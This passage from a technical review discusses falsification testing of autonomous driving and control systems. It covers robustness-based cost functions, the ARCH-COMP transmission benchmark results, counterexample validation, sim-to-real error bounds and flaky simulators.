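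Smoothing hardly helps with the scale problem. With k = 0.1 and margins of 1,200 and 5, the slope with respect to speed is about 10⁻⁵² times the slope with respect to engine speed. A much smaller k would give speed a noticeable effect on the cost, but would also widen the range in which the verdict is uncertain.

### How the tools perform now

Most of the eight tools in the 2026 competition use robustness in some form. The table gives the average number of simulations in successful searches, with the number of successes out of ten in brackets where some searches failed. Each search could use up to 1,500 simulations, except that CRLFal stopped at 100:

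| Tool | What guides the search | AT1 | AT6a | AT6b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | nothing | none found | 157 | 472 |
| ARIsTEO | robustness on a fast approximate model | none found | 270 | 982 (4) |
| ATheNA | robustness and a hand-written score | none found | 131 | 294 (9) |
| CRLFal | how much each step contributes to a violation | 31 | 34 | 53 |
| FlexiFal | a decision tree that predicts robustness | no entry | 228 | 265 |
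| ForeSee | robustness of one part at a time | 473 (8) | 108 | 252 |
| GLLMPro | a language model shown past robustness values | 1 | 31 | 317 (9) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | a statistical model of robustness | 1,132 (5) | 305 | 782 (6) |

The eighth tool, FalCAuN, has no results for this version of the inputs. It learns a simplified finite-state model of the system and checks that model against the formula, giving a true-or-false verdict instead of a robustness value.

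Robustness works best on AT1, because the formula contains only one signal. Random sampling found no violation in ten searches of 1,500 runs each, while some tools guided by robustness found one in most searches. Success also depends heavily on the optimiser. Ψ-TaLiRo's second search method, Part-X, divides the input space into regions and samples the promising ones. It succeeded in all ten searches, with an average of 31 runs. GLLMPro found a violation on its first run every time, before it had any robustness values, presumably because a language model can predict that full throttle and no brake will make a car go fast.

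For AT6a, where the scale problem occurs, none of the tools that rely mainly on the robustness of the whole formula clearly beat random sampling. The number of random runs needed to find a failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so random sampling's average of 157 over ten searches has a standard error of about 50. ForeSee's average of 108 is within one standard error of that. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives ForeSee an average of 57 for the same requirement.

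CRLFal and GLLMPro beat random sampling by more than chance would explain. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning and rewards each step for its contribution to a violation, rather than relying on a single number at the end of a run. In 2025 another tool, FReaK, averaged 25 runs. It does use robustness, but it fits a linear model to the simulations and calculates the least robust run the model allows. Because it solves for the whole formula at once instead of following small changes in cost, the hidden speed margin probably matters less.

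The run counts don't include all the effort. ATheNA's team reverse-engineered the model before writing its scores, and FlexiFal's team used trial and error to look for the smallest initial data set that still worked. But Ψ-TaLiRo's count for AT6a includes work on other requirements, because its main method looks for violations of all ten transmission requirements within a single budget of 1,500 runs. Khandait and colleagues declare no winner in the 2026 competition.

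For the gear requirements, where robustness takes only two values, random sampling is hard to beat. A random search needed 21 runs for AT51, while the tools' averages ranged from 10 to 86. For the similar requirement about fourth gear, it needed 48 runs and GLLMPro needed 161.

Part-X also estimates what share of all possible inputs violates a requirement, but these estimates are inconsistent with the other published figures. For AT6a, its 95% confidence interval is 5.8% to 19.4%, so random sampling should need between 5 and 17 runs on average. It needed 157, which suggests a share of about 0.6%. The gap is larger for AT6b. Either the two methods sampled the inputs differently or the interval is wrong. Khandait and colleagues report the estimates without analysing them, and a tester should not use them as failure probabilities.

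### Checking the counterexamples

Until 2021, the competition relied on each team's own count of successes. That year, the organisers began to collect the inputs and rerun them in a separate program (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, 2021). The program checks that the inputs stay within the permitted range, that the run violates the requirement, and that the reported robustness agrees with the verdict.

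FalCAuN had the largest discrepancies on the transmission. The checker confirmed 12 of the 46 counterexamples it submitted for AT6a, none of the 49 for AT6b and none of the 77 for AT6c. Ernst and colleagues describe the unconfirmed ones as near misses that may still interest a designer. They put the average robustness for these requirements at about 18 and call this double the permitted tolerance, but the tolerance they list is 1.

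Many other problems were clerical. ForeSee reported 31 successes on AT1, but the checker accepted only 14 because the data showed more simulations than the rules allowed. Its team blamed a reporting error. One team copied a formula incorrectly, and another pasted in the wrong result. A file in the competition's repository gave the maximum brake value as 350 instead of 325. Some early results were wrong because tools computed the robustness of a gear differently.

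The checker was also wrong at times. It was part of FalStar, one of the competing tools, and used FalStar's incorrect time limits for AT6c, so it rejected correct counterexamples from other teams until the organisers found the error. Agreement between a tool and a checker is weak evidence that a result is correct if both use the same code or settings.

Even with the right formula, two computers may calculate slightly different runs. Switching to a newer version of MATLAB, the software that runs the models, changed some of FalStar's results by between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁰. To allow for larger differences, Ernst and colleagues accepted a reported counterexample if the recalculated robustness was below a small positive tolerance, rather than below zero. For AT1 the tolerance was 1.2, so a drive that peaked at 119 could count as a violation of a limit of 120 if the tool had reported it as one.

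Later checks have rejected some valid results. In the fuel control benchmark, the throttle angle must be below 61.2 degrees. The checker rejected some inputs just below this limit because the file format had rounded them to exactly 61.2. In 2025 it also rejected several counterexamples for a magnet controller that the organisers then confirmed by hand. Nobody had time to find the cause, since the checker's developer had left the competition.

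### Between the samples

FalCAuN's errors have a more basic cause. It represents a run by widely spaced samples, at least one second apart in 2021, and a formula can be false at the samples but true of the continuous run.

Sampling cannot produce a false counterexample for AT1, because a speed above 120 at any sample breaks the limit, whatever the car does between samples. Sampling can still miss a violation, as it did when the car clipped the pedestrian between two samples. Violating AT6a, however, requires the engine to stay below 3,000 rpm at every moment for 30 seconds. If the engine speed is 2,800 rpm at every sample but rises to 3,018 between two of them, the samples show a violation that did not happen. This probably explains many of the counterexamples that the checker rejected. Newer versions of FalCAuN also track the highest and lowest values between samples, which solves the problem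 for formulas without nested time operators.

In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas gave a general condition under which samples are enough to show that a continuous run satisfies a formula. The signals must not change by more than E between one sample and the next, and the robustness calculated from the samples must be greater than E. If the formula has time limits, its intervals may first need small adjustments, because an event can fall just inside an interval while the nearest sample falls outside it. The bound on minimum distance in the crosswalk example is a special case, with half a time step in place of a whole one.

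The competition's models use steps of 0.01 seconds. If the car's speed can change by at most 10 per second, E is 0.1 for AT1, so a sampled robustness above 0.1 guarantees that the car kept to the limit. If engine speed can change by up to 5,000 rpm per second, E is 50 rpm, so a sampled peak below 2,950 rpm guarantees that the engine stayed below 3,000. With samples two seconds apart, E would be 10,000 rpm, and no run of this engine could have a robustness above that. To guarantee a violation, a tester can apply the same result to "not AT1" or "not AT6a".

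AT6a combines two signals with different units, and a single E has to cover both, so it would be 50. A run whose robustness of 5 comes entirely from the speed margin would then fail the test, even though speed can change by only 0.1 between samples. Checking each margin against its own bound avoids this.

The condition gives no guarantee for the gear requirements at any sampling rate, because the gear jumps from one value to another. A tester needs the simulator's record of gear changes to rule out a brief shift between two samples.

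## Full driving software: whether near misses lead to collisions

A temporal logic formula ensures that the cost has the right sign, but the cost guides a search well only if low-cost safe runs lie close to failures. For collisions, a slight change to a run with a small miss distance, such as another car changing lanes half a second later, should often produce a crash. This is plausible for the simple driver model at the crosswalk, which follows one formula. Complete driving software also has to recognise objects, predict their movements and choose between manoeuvres, so a slight change in traffic can make it behave quite differently.

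Near misses in real traffic are also an uncertain sign of danger. *Simulating the Unseen*, a 2025 paper on crash prediction, notes that many events with a time-to-collision below 1.5 s end safely. It describes such measures as reliable for ranking severity but not for quantifying risk. This limitation matters more for estimating failure rates than for finding failures.

### Failures in easier situations

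In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) checked, for eight driving systems, whether a system that handles a hard situation also handles easier ones. In one test, the system merges ahead of an approaching car. This gets easier if that car starts further away or there is more free road beyond the merge.

Five of the eight systems sometimes passed a harder test and then failed an easier one. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the affected types of situation. A search that only makes situations harder would miss these failures.

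As expected, most failures occurred near the point where the system switches from waiting to going. At intersections with yield signs, seven of the eight systems failed this way in 47.5% to 71.5% of tests. The difficulty of these tests depends on where the vehicles start, not on the miss distance, so the results are only indirect evidence about distance as a cost.

### Searching around near misses

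Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested more directly whether near misses lead to collisions. Their tool, Foresee (unrelated to ForeSee, the transmission tool), takes a run without a collision, picks out its riskiest moments and simulates variants of the few seconds around each. It ranks the moments in four steps:

1. It keeps the vehicles that came within 10 m of the tested car and the pedestrians who came within 50 m.
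2. It checks which of these crossed the tested car's path, and which did so close to the car.
3. For the others, it adds small errors to the tested car's speed and turning rate, and checks whether any of the altered paths comes within 2 m of them.
4. It ranks the moments by the resulting risk category and by whether they involve a pedestrian or a vehicle. Among equals, it puts the closest approach to the tested car's path first.

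The ranking has no threshold, and a variant counts as a failure if the simulator records a collision. Foresee can create a variant by replacing a nearby vehicle with a different vehicle model or by giving the closest vehicle a random steering angle.

Naziri and Stocco used Foresee on InterFuser and Transfuser, two driving systems that use neural networks to drive from camera and lidar data. They started from 103 collision-free routes in CARLA for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser, and simulated four variants of each chosen moment. For comparison, a proximity-only version used just the first step and took the moments in the order in which they occurred. With ten-second clips, the results were:

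| System | Most moments per route | Risk-based ranking | Proximity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 1 | 24 collisions from 88 moments | 9 from 90 |
| InterFuser | 2 | 57 from 174 | 19 from 181 |
| InterFuser | 4 | 93 from 274 | 30 from 335 |
| Transfuser | 1 | 13 from 81 | 12 from 104 |
| Transfuser | 2 | 22 from 132 | 17 from 203 |
| Transfuser | 4 | 28 from 179 | 34 from 384 |

On InterFuser, the risk-based ranking found about three times as many collisions as the proximity-only version. On Transfuser, with up to four moments per route, the proximity-only version found more collisions but needed more than twice as many moments.

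The overall figures for Transfuser combine traffic situations with opposite results. In the three situations at junctions, the proximity-only version found 18 collisions from 188 moments, and the risk-based ranking found two from 64. Proximity therefore found more collisions per moment there as well as more in total, perhaps because the path checks discarded relevant vehicles. In the other two situations, the risk-based ranking found 26 collisions from 115 moments, and the proximity-only version found 16 from 196.

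Choosing moments at random gave about 0.12 collisions per moment on both systems, compared with 0.09 for the proximity-only version. Having another road user within the radius therefore predicted collisions no better than chance. The proximity-only version treats a car 9 m away the same as one 0.5 m away, so this result does not show that miss distance is a poor guide. Foresee's own ranking also uses distance in several steps. The study did not try ranking the moments by clearance, which would be a fairer test.

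Naziri and Stocco also simulated variants around every second of InterFuser's routes. This exhaustive search took 66.5 hours and produced 233 collisions. Foresee found 94, or 40% as many, in 6.4 hours, about a tenth of the time. The other collisions came from moments Foresee had not selected, but some of the 233 may be near duplicates because the clips in the exhaustive search overlap.

A classifier trained on data from the exhaustive search used the minimum time-to-collision, the distance and the relative speed to predict which encounters would lead to a collision. Only 12% to 41% of the encounters it flagged did, depending on the traffic situation. In one situation, some failures came from encounters at distances of more than 150 m. The paper does not give the share of all encounters that led to a collision, so we can't tell how much better than chance these predictions were.

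The variants are not always slight changes either, because the random steering angle can take any value the simulator accepts. The closest vehicle may therefore swerve hard into the tested car. About three-quarters of Foresee's collisions were side impacts, and the study does not assess whether the tested car could have avoided them.

### Searching for conflicts first

A distance cost can also lead a search to the same kind of collision repeatedly. A genetic algorithm keeps the runs with the best scores and varies them to produce the next generation. If the closest passes all involve a car cutting in from the left, most of the next generation will too. The algorithm will discard a run in which two cars cross the same spot two seconds apart, because the cars are never close together, even though a change in speed could make them collide.

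*From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for conflicts first. It defines a conflict as two vehicles reaching the same place within 3 seconds of each other. It calls a gap of 3 to 15 seconds a spatial conflict, which the search tries to turn into a conflict.

The first stage uses a genetic algorithm to maximise the number of conflicts involving the tested car. If another vehicle reaches the shared place too late, the algorithm raises that vehicle's speed by 1 m/s from the start of the run until it gets there. If the vehicle arrives too early, the algorithm lowers its speed by the same amount. After five rounds, the scenario with the most conflicts goes to the second stage.

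The second stage changes speeds just before a chosen conflict and maximises

(1/N) × Σ(3 − Δtᵢ) + (3 − Δt_min),

where N is the number of conflicts, Δtᵢ is the time gap in conflict i, and Δt_min is the smallest gap. Putting a minus sign in front turns this score into a cost. A run with gaps of 0.5 and 2.5 s scores 1.5 + 2.5 = 4. Without the milder conflict it would score 5, so the second stage can favour dropping conflicts that the first stage worked to collect.

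Neither score has a threshold that separates collisions from safe runs, so a collision sensor identifies the failures. In the first stage, a run with ten harmless conflicts scores higher than a run with a single conflict that ends in a crash. In the second, a threshold of zero gap would miss some collisions if the times refer to the cars' centres. In the earlier crossroads example, the cars collided even though their centres reached the crossing point 0.6 s apart.

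Chen and colleagues tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, with 1,600 search steps per search and three searches per method. The averages were:

| Setting | Method | Collisions | Types of collision | Steps to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | Conflicts, then collisions | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| Straight road | AV-Fuzzer, guided by distance | 302 | 5 | 13 |
| Straight road | MOSAT, with several objectives | 266 | 9 | 7 |
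| Straight road | Second stage only | 197 | 7 | not given |
| Whole map | Conflicts, then collisions | 178 | 13 | 20 |
| Whole map | Legend, starting from accident reports | 110 | 11 | 11 |

AV-Fuzzer found almost as many collisions as the two-stage method, but fewer than half as many types. Distance was thus a good guide to collisions in general, but not to new types. Removing the first stage of the two-stage method reduced both the number and the variety of collisions it found, which is the clearest evidence that searching for conflicts helps. The method's lead over MOSAT is less certain, because the number of types it found varied from 9 to 12 across its three searches, and the researchers sorted the collisions into types by eye.

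### Robustness used only for the verdict

In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive cruise control with lane changing, a much simpler system than Apollo. A reinforcement learning agent drives a car in front of several others and tries to make them crash into one another while staying safe itself.

The specification describes the attacker's goal, so positive robustness marks a counterexample, the reverse of the usual sign. At some moment, two of the following cars must come within a safe distance d of each other, and the attacker must always stay more than d from the car behind it. By the standard rules, the robustness is

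min(d − smallest gap between the following cars, attacker's smallest gap − d).

Suppose d is 2 m and the attacker always keeps a 6 m gap. If two of the following cars get as close as 0.5 m to each other, the robustness is min(1.5, 4) = 1.5 and the attack succeeds. If they get no closer than 2.1 m, the robustness is −0.1, and if they stay 30 m apart, it is −28.

Robustness therefore distinguishes a near miss from an uneventful run, but the reward does not. At the end of a run, the agent receives one fixed reward if the robustness is positive and another if it is not. Before that, it receives rewards only for moving forward and for speed. Neither measures the gaps between the cars behind, so the agent gets little guidance towards the threshold.

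Chang and colleagues compared the agent with a cross-entropy search in four repetitions of 1,000 runs each. In a single lane, the agent found an average of 104 counterexamples and the cross-entropy search found 528. With several lanes, the agent found 155 and the cross-entropy search 118. But each simulation there took 7.2 s for the agent and 2.2 s for the cross-entropy search, so the cross-entropy search found about 2.5 times as many counterexamples per hour. Its counterexamples were less severe, with a risk score of 0.23 against the agent's 0.40. Chang and colleagues did not test a reward based on the size of the robustness, so their results do not show how much the agent would gain from one.

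### Weighted sums and separate objectives

Cost functions for driving software tend to use distance alone, a weighted sum of several measures, or several separate objectives. Distance alone works well if the requirement is about distance. For lane keeping, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane during a run. The test fails if this distance exceeds a fixed limit, so the same measure guides the search and determines whether the test fails.

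A tester who also cares about comfort or progress may add terms for these to the cost function. Suppose the cost is the average of a clearance term and a smoothness term. The clearance term rises from 0 at contact to 1 at 10 m or more, and the smoothness term rises from 0 for the hardest braking to 1 for a perfectly smooth ride.

| Run | Clearance term | Smoothness term | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
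| Car brakes hard but hits a pedestrian | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Car brakes hard and stops 1 m short | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Car hits a pedestrian without braking | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Uneventful drive | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The successful stop has a lower cost than the collision without braking, so any threshold that classifies both collisions as failures also classifies the stop as one. The sum can still guide a search, for instance from the uneventful drive to the emergency stop and then to the collision with hard braking.

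Giving clearance more than 89% of the weight would sort these four runs correctly. But if the car stopped 1 cm short instead of 1 m, clearance would need almost 99.9% of the weight, and no weight below 100% works for every possible gap. Using a constant, as in adaptive stress testing, works better. Subtracting 1 from the cost of every collision puts the threshold at zero.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, use a similar bonus. Their rewards for small distances and short times-to-collision lie between 0 and 1 but jump to 10 in a collision. The weighted version averages the rewards for two objectives at each step, and a run has at most five steps. The total reward is therefore at most 5 for a safe run and at least 5 for a run with a collision, if one of the objectives has the bonus. With ten steps, a safe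 run could total up to 10 and score higher than one that collides in the first step. Three of the ten pairs of objectives they tested combine only route progress, comfort and speed, so they have no collision bonus.

They compared this average with a method that predicts the future reward for each objective separately. The method still weights the objectives when it chooses an action, but it draws new weights for each training run, so it learns to handle many trade-offs. In tests of InterFuser on six roads, it generally found more runs that broke both requirements, and a wider variety of them, while the fixed average found more severe violations. In many cases, the two were about equally effective.

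The way Wu and colleagues count violations makes this result harder to interpret. They take the smallest distance in each step, average these over the run and count a violation if the average is below 5 m. A run with smallest distances of 14, 9 and 2.5 m in three steps averages 8.5 m, so it would not count as a distance violation even if the last step was a collision. They count collisions separately, but the number of distance violations is not a reliable measure of how many runs came dangerously close.

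Adding objectives does not necessarily reduce the number of collisions a search finds. In *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026), adding objectives for feasible and natural driving raised the average number of new collision trajectories from 381 to 428 per search. The other driver's actions also shifted towards hard braking, a more realistic cause of crashes than accelerating towards other vehicles.

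### Language models that propose scenarios

In Teach-to-Crash, the method of Ghazal and colleagues, a small language model called the Student writes driving scenarios in batches of ten. Each scenario specifies the speeds of two other vehicles and their positions around the tested car. The Student receives the outcomes of the last ten runs, including whether each ended in a collision and how soon.

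A stronger model, the Teacher, advises the Student when the search stops improving. The framework measures improvement by the collision rate over the last ten runs and an average time-to-collision. The search counts as improving only if each number either reaches its target or improves by a set amount. The framework also computes a weighted sum of distance and time measures for each run, but only for later analysis.

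PAFOT, an older method, uses a genetic algorithm to optimise a weighted sum of the same kind. Averaged over two speed settings for the tested car, 91% of Teach-to-Crash's scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% of PAFOT's. Teach-to-Crash also found about 404 distinct collision scenarios per search, compared with 246 for PAFOT. PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour, 179 against 136, though its results varied widely between searches. A language model can therefore search effectively without a weighted cost, at least in this setting, but it still needs a collision sensor to identify the failures.

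It is less clear whether the numbers used to trigger the Teacher help find collisions. Ghazal and colleagues describe its interventions as infrequent, but it guided 78% of the scenarios at one speed setting and 90% at the other. They emphasise that guided scenarios produced over 77% of the collisions, but that is about their share of all scenarios. Guided scenarios ended in collisions slightly less often than unguided ones, at 90.8% against 92.6% for the first setting and 90.3% against 91.8% for the second. The advice may still have been useful, since the Teacher stepped in when the search was struggling. Running the Student alone for whole searches would be a fairer test.

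Collisions were also common enough in these experiments for the collision rate to show whether the search was improving. If collisions were rare, the rate over ten runs would almost always be zero, and the search would need a graded measure such as miss distance.

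## Simulator and test track: how far the threshold can be trusted

A simulated collision does not show that the real car would have crashed. To test whether simulated results carry over to real cars, Fremont and colleagues looked for failures in a simulator, then repeated some of the runs with a real car on a test track.

### Seven test cases on the track

The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, a 2019 version of Baidu's driving software. For the simulator, the team built a detailed 3D copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection and meets a pedestrian who starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on.

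The disturbance trajectory is just three numbers: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The specification requires the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so the centre of a pedestrian straight ahead needs to be only slightly more than 0.4 m from the bumper.

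Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 random cases, of which 2% violated the specification. They plotted each case's margin (its minimum distance minus 2.5 m) against the pedestrian's timing and picked seven cases by eye. Two were failures. Three were "marginal" cases, which passed but lay close to failures in the plot. The last two were safe cases with safe neighbours. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road:

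| Test case | Simulated minimum distance (m) | Minimum distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure 1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Failure 2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
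| Safe 2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

On the track, five of the eight runs that tested simulated failures also failed (62.5%), and 14 of the 15 that tested simulated passes also passed (93.3%). If simulated results had no bearing on track results, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the simulator was informative. But the sample is so small that, even if all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 24% to 91% for the failures and 68% to nearly 100% for the passes. All 23 runs also come from one scenario and seven hand-picked cases, so neither percentage applies to simulated runs in general.

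The only simulated pass that failed on the track came from the third marginal case, which had the second-largest simulated distance of the seven. Ranking the cases by simulated distance alone would have put it near the bottom. Its neighbours in the plot indicated the risk of failure better than its own cost value did.

The track runs also showed what was wrong with the software. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the sixth (the run with a minimum distance of 2.06 m), Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, crept forward and hit it.

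### Why the distances differed

Some of the difference came from the equipment. The platform could not start itself at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated the actual timings of four track runs, five times each.

The real and simulated paths of the car still differed by 5 to 11 units, on a measure that counts a displacement of 1 m the same as a delay of 1 s. The repeated simulations differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7 units. Because the simulator is deterministic, this variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

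The track runs also varied widely, with minimum distances from 3.40 to 14.38 m in the second marginal case. A simulator that returns one distance per test case must be wrong by at least half that range, about 5.5 m, for at least one of those runs, however good its physics.

### An error band around the threshold

Suppose the simulated cost of a run never differs from the real cost by more than δ. If the simulated cost is at least ε + δ, the real cost is at least ε, so the real run is safe. If the simulated cost is below ε − δ, the real cost is below ε, so the real run is a failure. If the simulated cost falls between these bounds, the real run could be either safe or a failure.

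Suppose the car must keep a clearance of at least 1 m, so ε = 1 m. Suppose also that the simulator gets the car's heading right and, at every moment, places the car within 0.5 m and the pedestrian within 0.3 m of their real positions. The simulated clearance is then wrong by at most 0.8 m at any moment, and so is its minimum over the run, which gives δ = 0.8 m.

| Simulated clearance | Verdict in simulation | Verdict in the world |
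|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m or more | safe | safe |
| from 1 m to 1.8 m | safe | undecided |
| from 0.2 m to 1 m | failure | undecided |
| below 0.2 m | failure | failure |

The undecided band is 2δ wide, or 1.6 m here. (The allowance for motion between time steps comes on top, and raises the 1.8 m further.)

If δ is larger than ε, even a simulated collision, where clearance is at its minimum of zero, doesn't prove that the real run would fail. At GoMentum, the threshold was 2.5 m and the largest difference between simulated and real clearance was 9.6 m, so simulated failures could only suggest real ones.

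A tester can narrow the band by using a separate bound for each direction of error. In 17 of the 23 track runs, the real distance was larger than the simulated one. The simulator overestimated the distance by at most 3.91 m, so the bound for safe verdicts could be 3.91 m instead of 9.6 m. Even then, a simulated run would need a minimum distance of 2.5 + 3.91 = 6.41 m to count as safe on the track, and none of the seven cases reached that.

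### A bound that holds with some probability

A tester has to estimate δ from pairs of simulated and real runs. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) describe a simple way to do this in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*. The tester collects k pairs, sorts their differences from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position 0.95(k + 1), rounded up. There is at least a 95% probability that the difference in a new pair, drawn in the same way, will be no larger than this.

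A 95% bound needs at least 19 pairs, and with exactly 19 it equals the largest difference. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list and the method gives no bound. A 99% bound needs at least 99 pairs. At GoMentum, about eight people spent half a day setting up and another half day on around 25 runs. At that rate, a 95% bound takes a day on the track and a 99% bound takes four.

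When δ is an estimate of this kind, the chances of error add up. Suppose the simulated and real clearances differ by at most 0.8 m with a probability of 95%, and 97% of simulated runs have a clearance of at least 1.8 m. Then at least 92% of real runs keep the 1 m clearance. The 5% of runs with a larger difference and the 3% with a smaller simulated clearance might not overlap, so together they could make up 8% of runs.

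The 95% also refers to runs drawn at random, whereas a falsification search targets particular kinds of run. Among 1,000 ordinary runs, 50 might differ by more than 0.8 m, and all 50 could be emergency stops, where the simulator's model of tyre grip matters most. A search that steers towards emergency stops would then mostly find runs to which the bound does not apply. Qin and colleagues also define a stricter bound that covers every possible input at once, but it is harder to estimate because the tester has to collect pairs at many points across the input space and estimate how fast the difference can change between them.

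Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, deal with this problem by searching for the test with the largest expected difference in robustness between the simulator and the real system. With a stated probability, the real system's lowest expected robustness is at least the simulator's lowest minus this difference.

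Akella and colleagues tried this on a four-legged robot that had to reach a commanded speed without overshooting and then hold it. In simulation, its lowest robustness was 0.014, a narrow pass. The gap δ in their laboratory was 0.105, so the lower bound for the real robot was 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091. The worst laboratory run had a robustness of −0.045, which is a failure but still above the bound. A negative lower bound is compatible with either a pass or a failure, although Akella and colleagues treat it as a prediction of failure. On an outdoor ramp the gap was 0.127, so a δ measured in one environment may be too small for another.

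Two more recent papers refine the bound. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) also measures error as a difference in robustness, but between a predicted run and the actual one rather than between a simulator and a track. It widens the bound to allow for test runs that differ from the runs used to estimate it, which could help with the emergency stops if the tester can limit how different the new runs are. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) measures the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. It lets the gap vary with the system's state and control input, so the band could be narrow in gentle driving and wide in hard braking.

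An average gap can't replace δ, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) defines a "performance gap" as the difference between average performance in simulation and in the real world. If a simulator overestimates clearance by 2 m in half the runs and underestimates it by 2 m in the other half, the performance gap in clearance is zero, but δ is 2 m.

### When two simulators disagree

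Track runs are expensive, so testers often compare one simulator with another. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both a fast simulator and a detailed one. The fast simulators give the driving software the exact positions of other road users and simplify how vehicles move. Failures included coming within 1 m of a pedestrian while still moving and having a time-to-collision below 0.5 s.

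The two simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and in 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matching results were safe runs. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators, so most failing scenarios failed in only one.

Sorokin and colleagues write that the fast simulator missed failures more often than it raised false alarms. A footnote in their paper gives figures that imply the opposite, with two to three false alarms for every missed failure, and it seems to attach them to the wrong driving systems. Either way, the fast simulator caught at most about a quarter of the failures that the detailed one reported. When the searches looked for failures as a car cut in, those in the fast simulator ran about 600 tests each and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed, while those in the detailed simulator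 found 129 failures on average.

SimFusion learns from paired runs of a fast simulator and a detailed one to predict when the two will agree. It uses the fast one if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and the detailed one otherwise. It found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed simulations. Only part of this gain comes from the prediction, because SimFusion found 17% to 22% more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random.

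SimFusion runs fewer tests in the detailed simulator, but it misses some failures as a result. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of the fast simulator's passing tests in the detailed one, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the FrenetiX scenario. Raising the 0.8 threshold would send more tests to the detailed simulator and miss fewer failures, but each search would run fewer tests.

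The detailed simulator also only approximates the real world. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* relies on the idea that a verdict is more reliable when two simulators agree on it. Agreement helps rule out errors specific to one simulator, but not errors that both share, such as modelling a sloping road as flat.

### When the same test gives two verdicts

So far, a disturbance trajectory has determined the state trajectory, and therefore the cost, but in many driving simulators the same disturbances can produce different state trajectories. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran each test ten times with identical inputs. They call a test "soft flaky" if its cost varies between runs, and "hard flaky" if the cost falls on different sides of the threshold, so that the test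 passes in some runs and fails in others.

For the minimum distance to other cars, 4% to 6% of tests were hard flaky in three set-ups based on the CARLA simulator, compared with 74% in one based on BeamNG. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests to see what had changed between runs. Only one showed something physically impossible, a street that vanished from under the car. The others showed unstable control or small differences in ordinary driving, so discarding all flaky tests would lose real information.

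With Pylot, a driving system running in CARLA, random testing found 66 tests that violated the distance requirement when it ran each of 1,000 tests ten times, and 19 when it ran each test once. Repetition therefore exposes failures that a single run misses. It is an inefficient way to find them, though. The same 10,000 simulations, spent on 10,000 different tests, would have found about 190. (For a simpler CARLA controller, the paper lists 645 failing tests with ten runs each and none with one. Those figures can't both be right, because tests that fail at least once in ten runs should produce at least 65 failures per 1,000 single runs.)

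Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and the number of safety violations varied between runs in 40 of them. In one scenario, the car sometimes crossed a junction safely and sometimes hit another car. The researchers suspect that tiny rounding differences grow into different behaviour, and that some simulator tasks run in an unpredictable order. A simpler simulator, MetaDrive, gave identical results on every repeat of its 200 scenarios. However, a simulator can repeat the same error every time, so this repeatability gives no information about δ.

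If a simulator can give different results when the same disturbance trajectory is rerun, that trajectory has a probability of failure instead of a fixed pass or fail result. Ten passes in a row are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure probability of up to 26%. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend repeating at least 30 scenarios ten times each before an experiment starts, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run.

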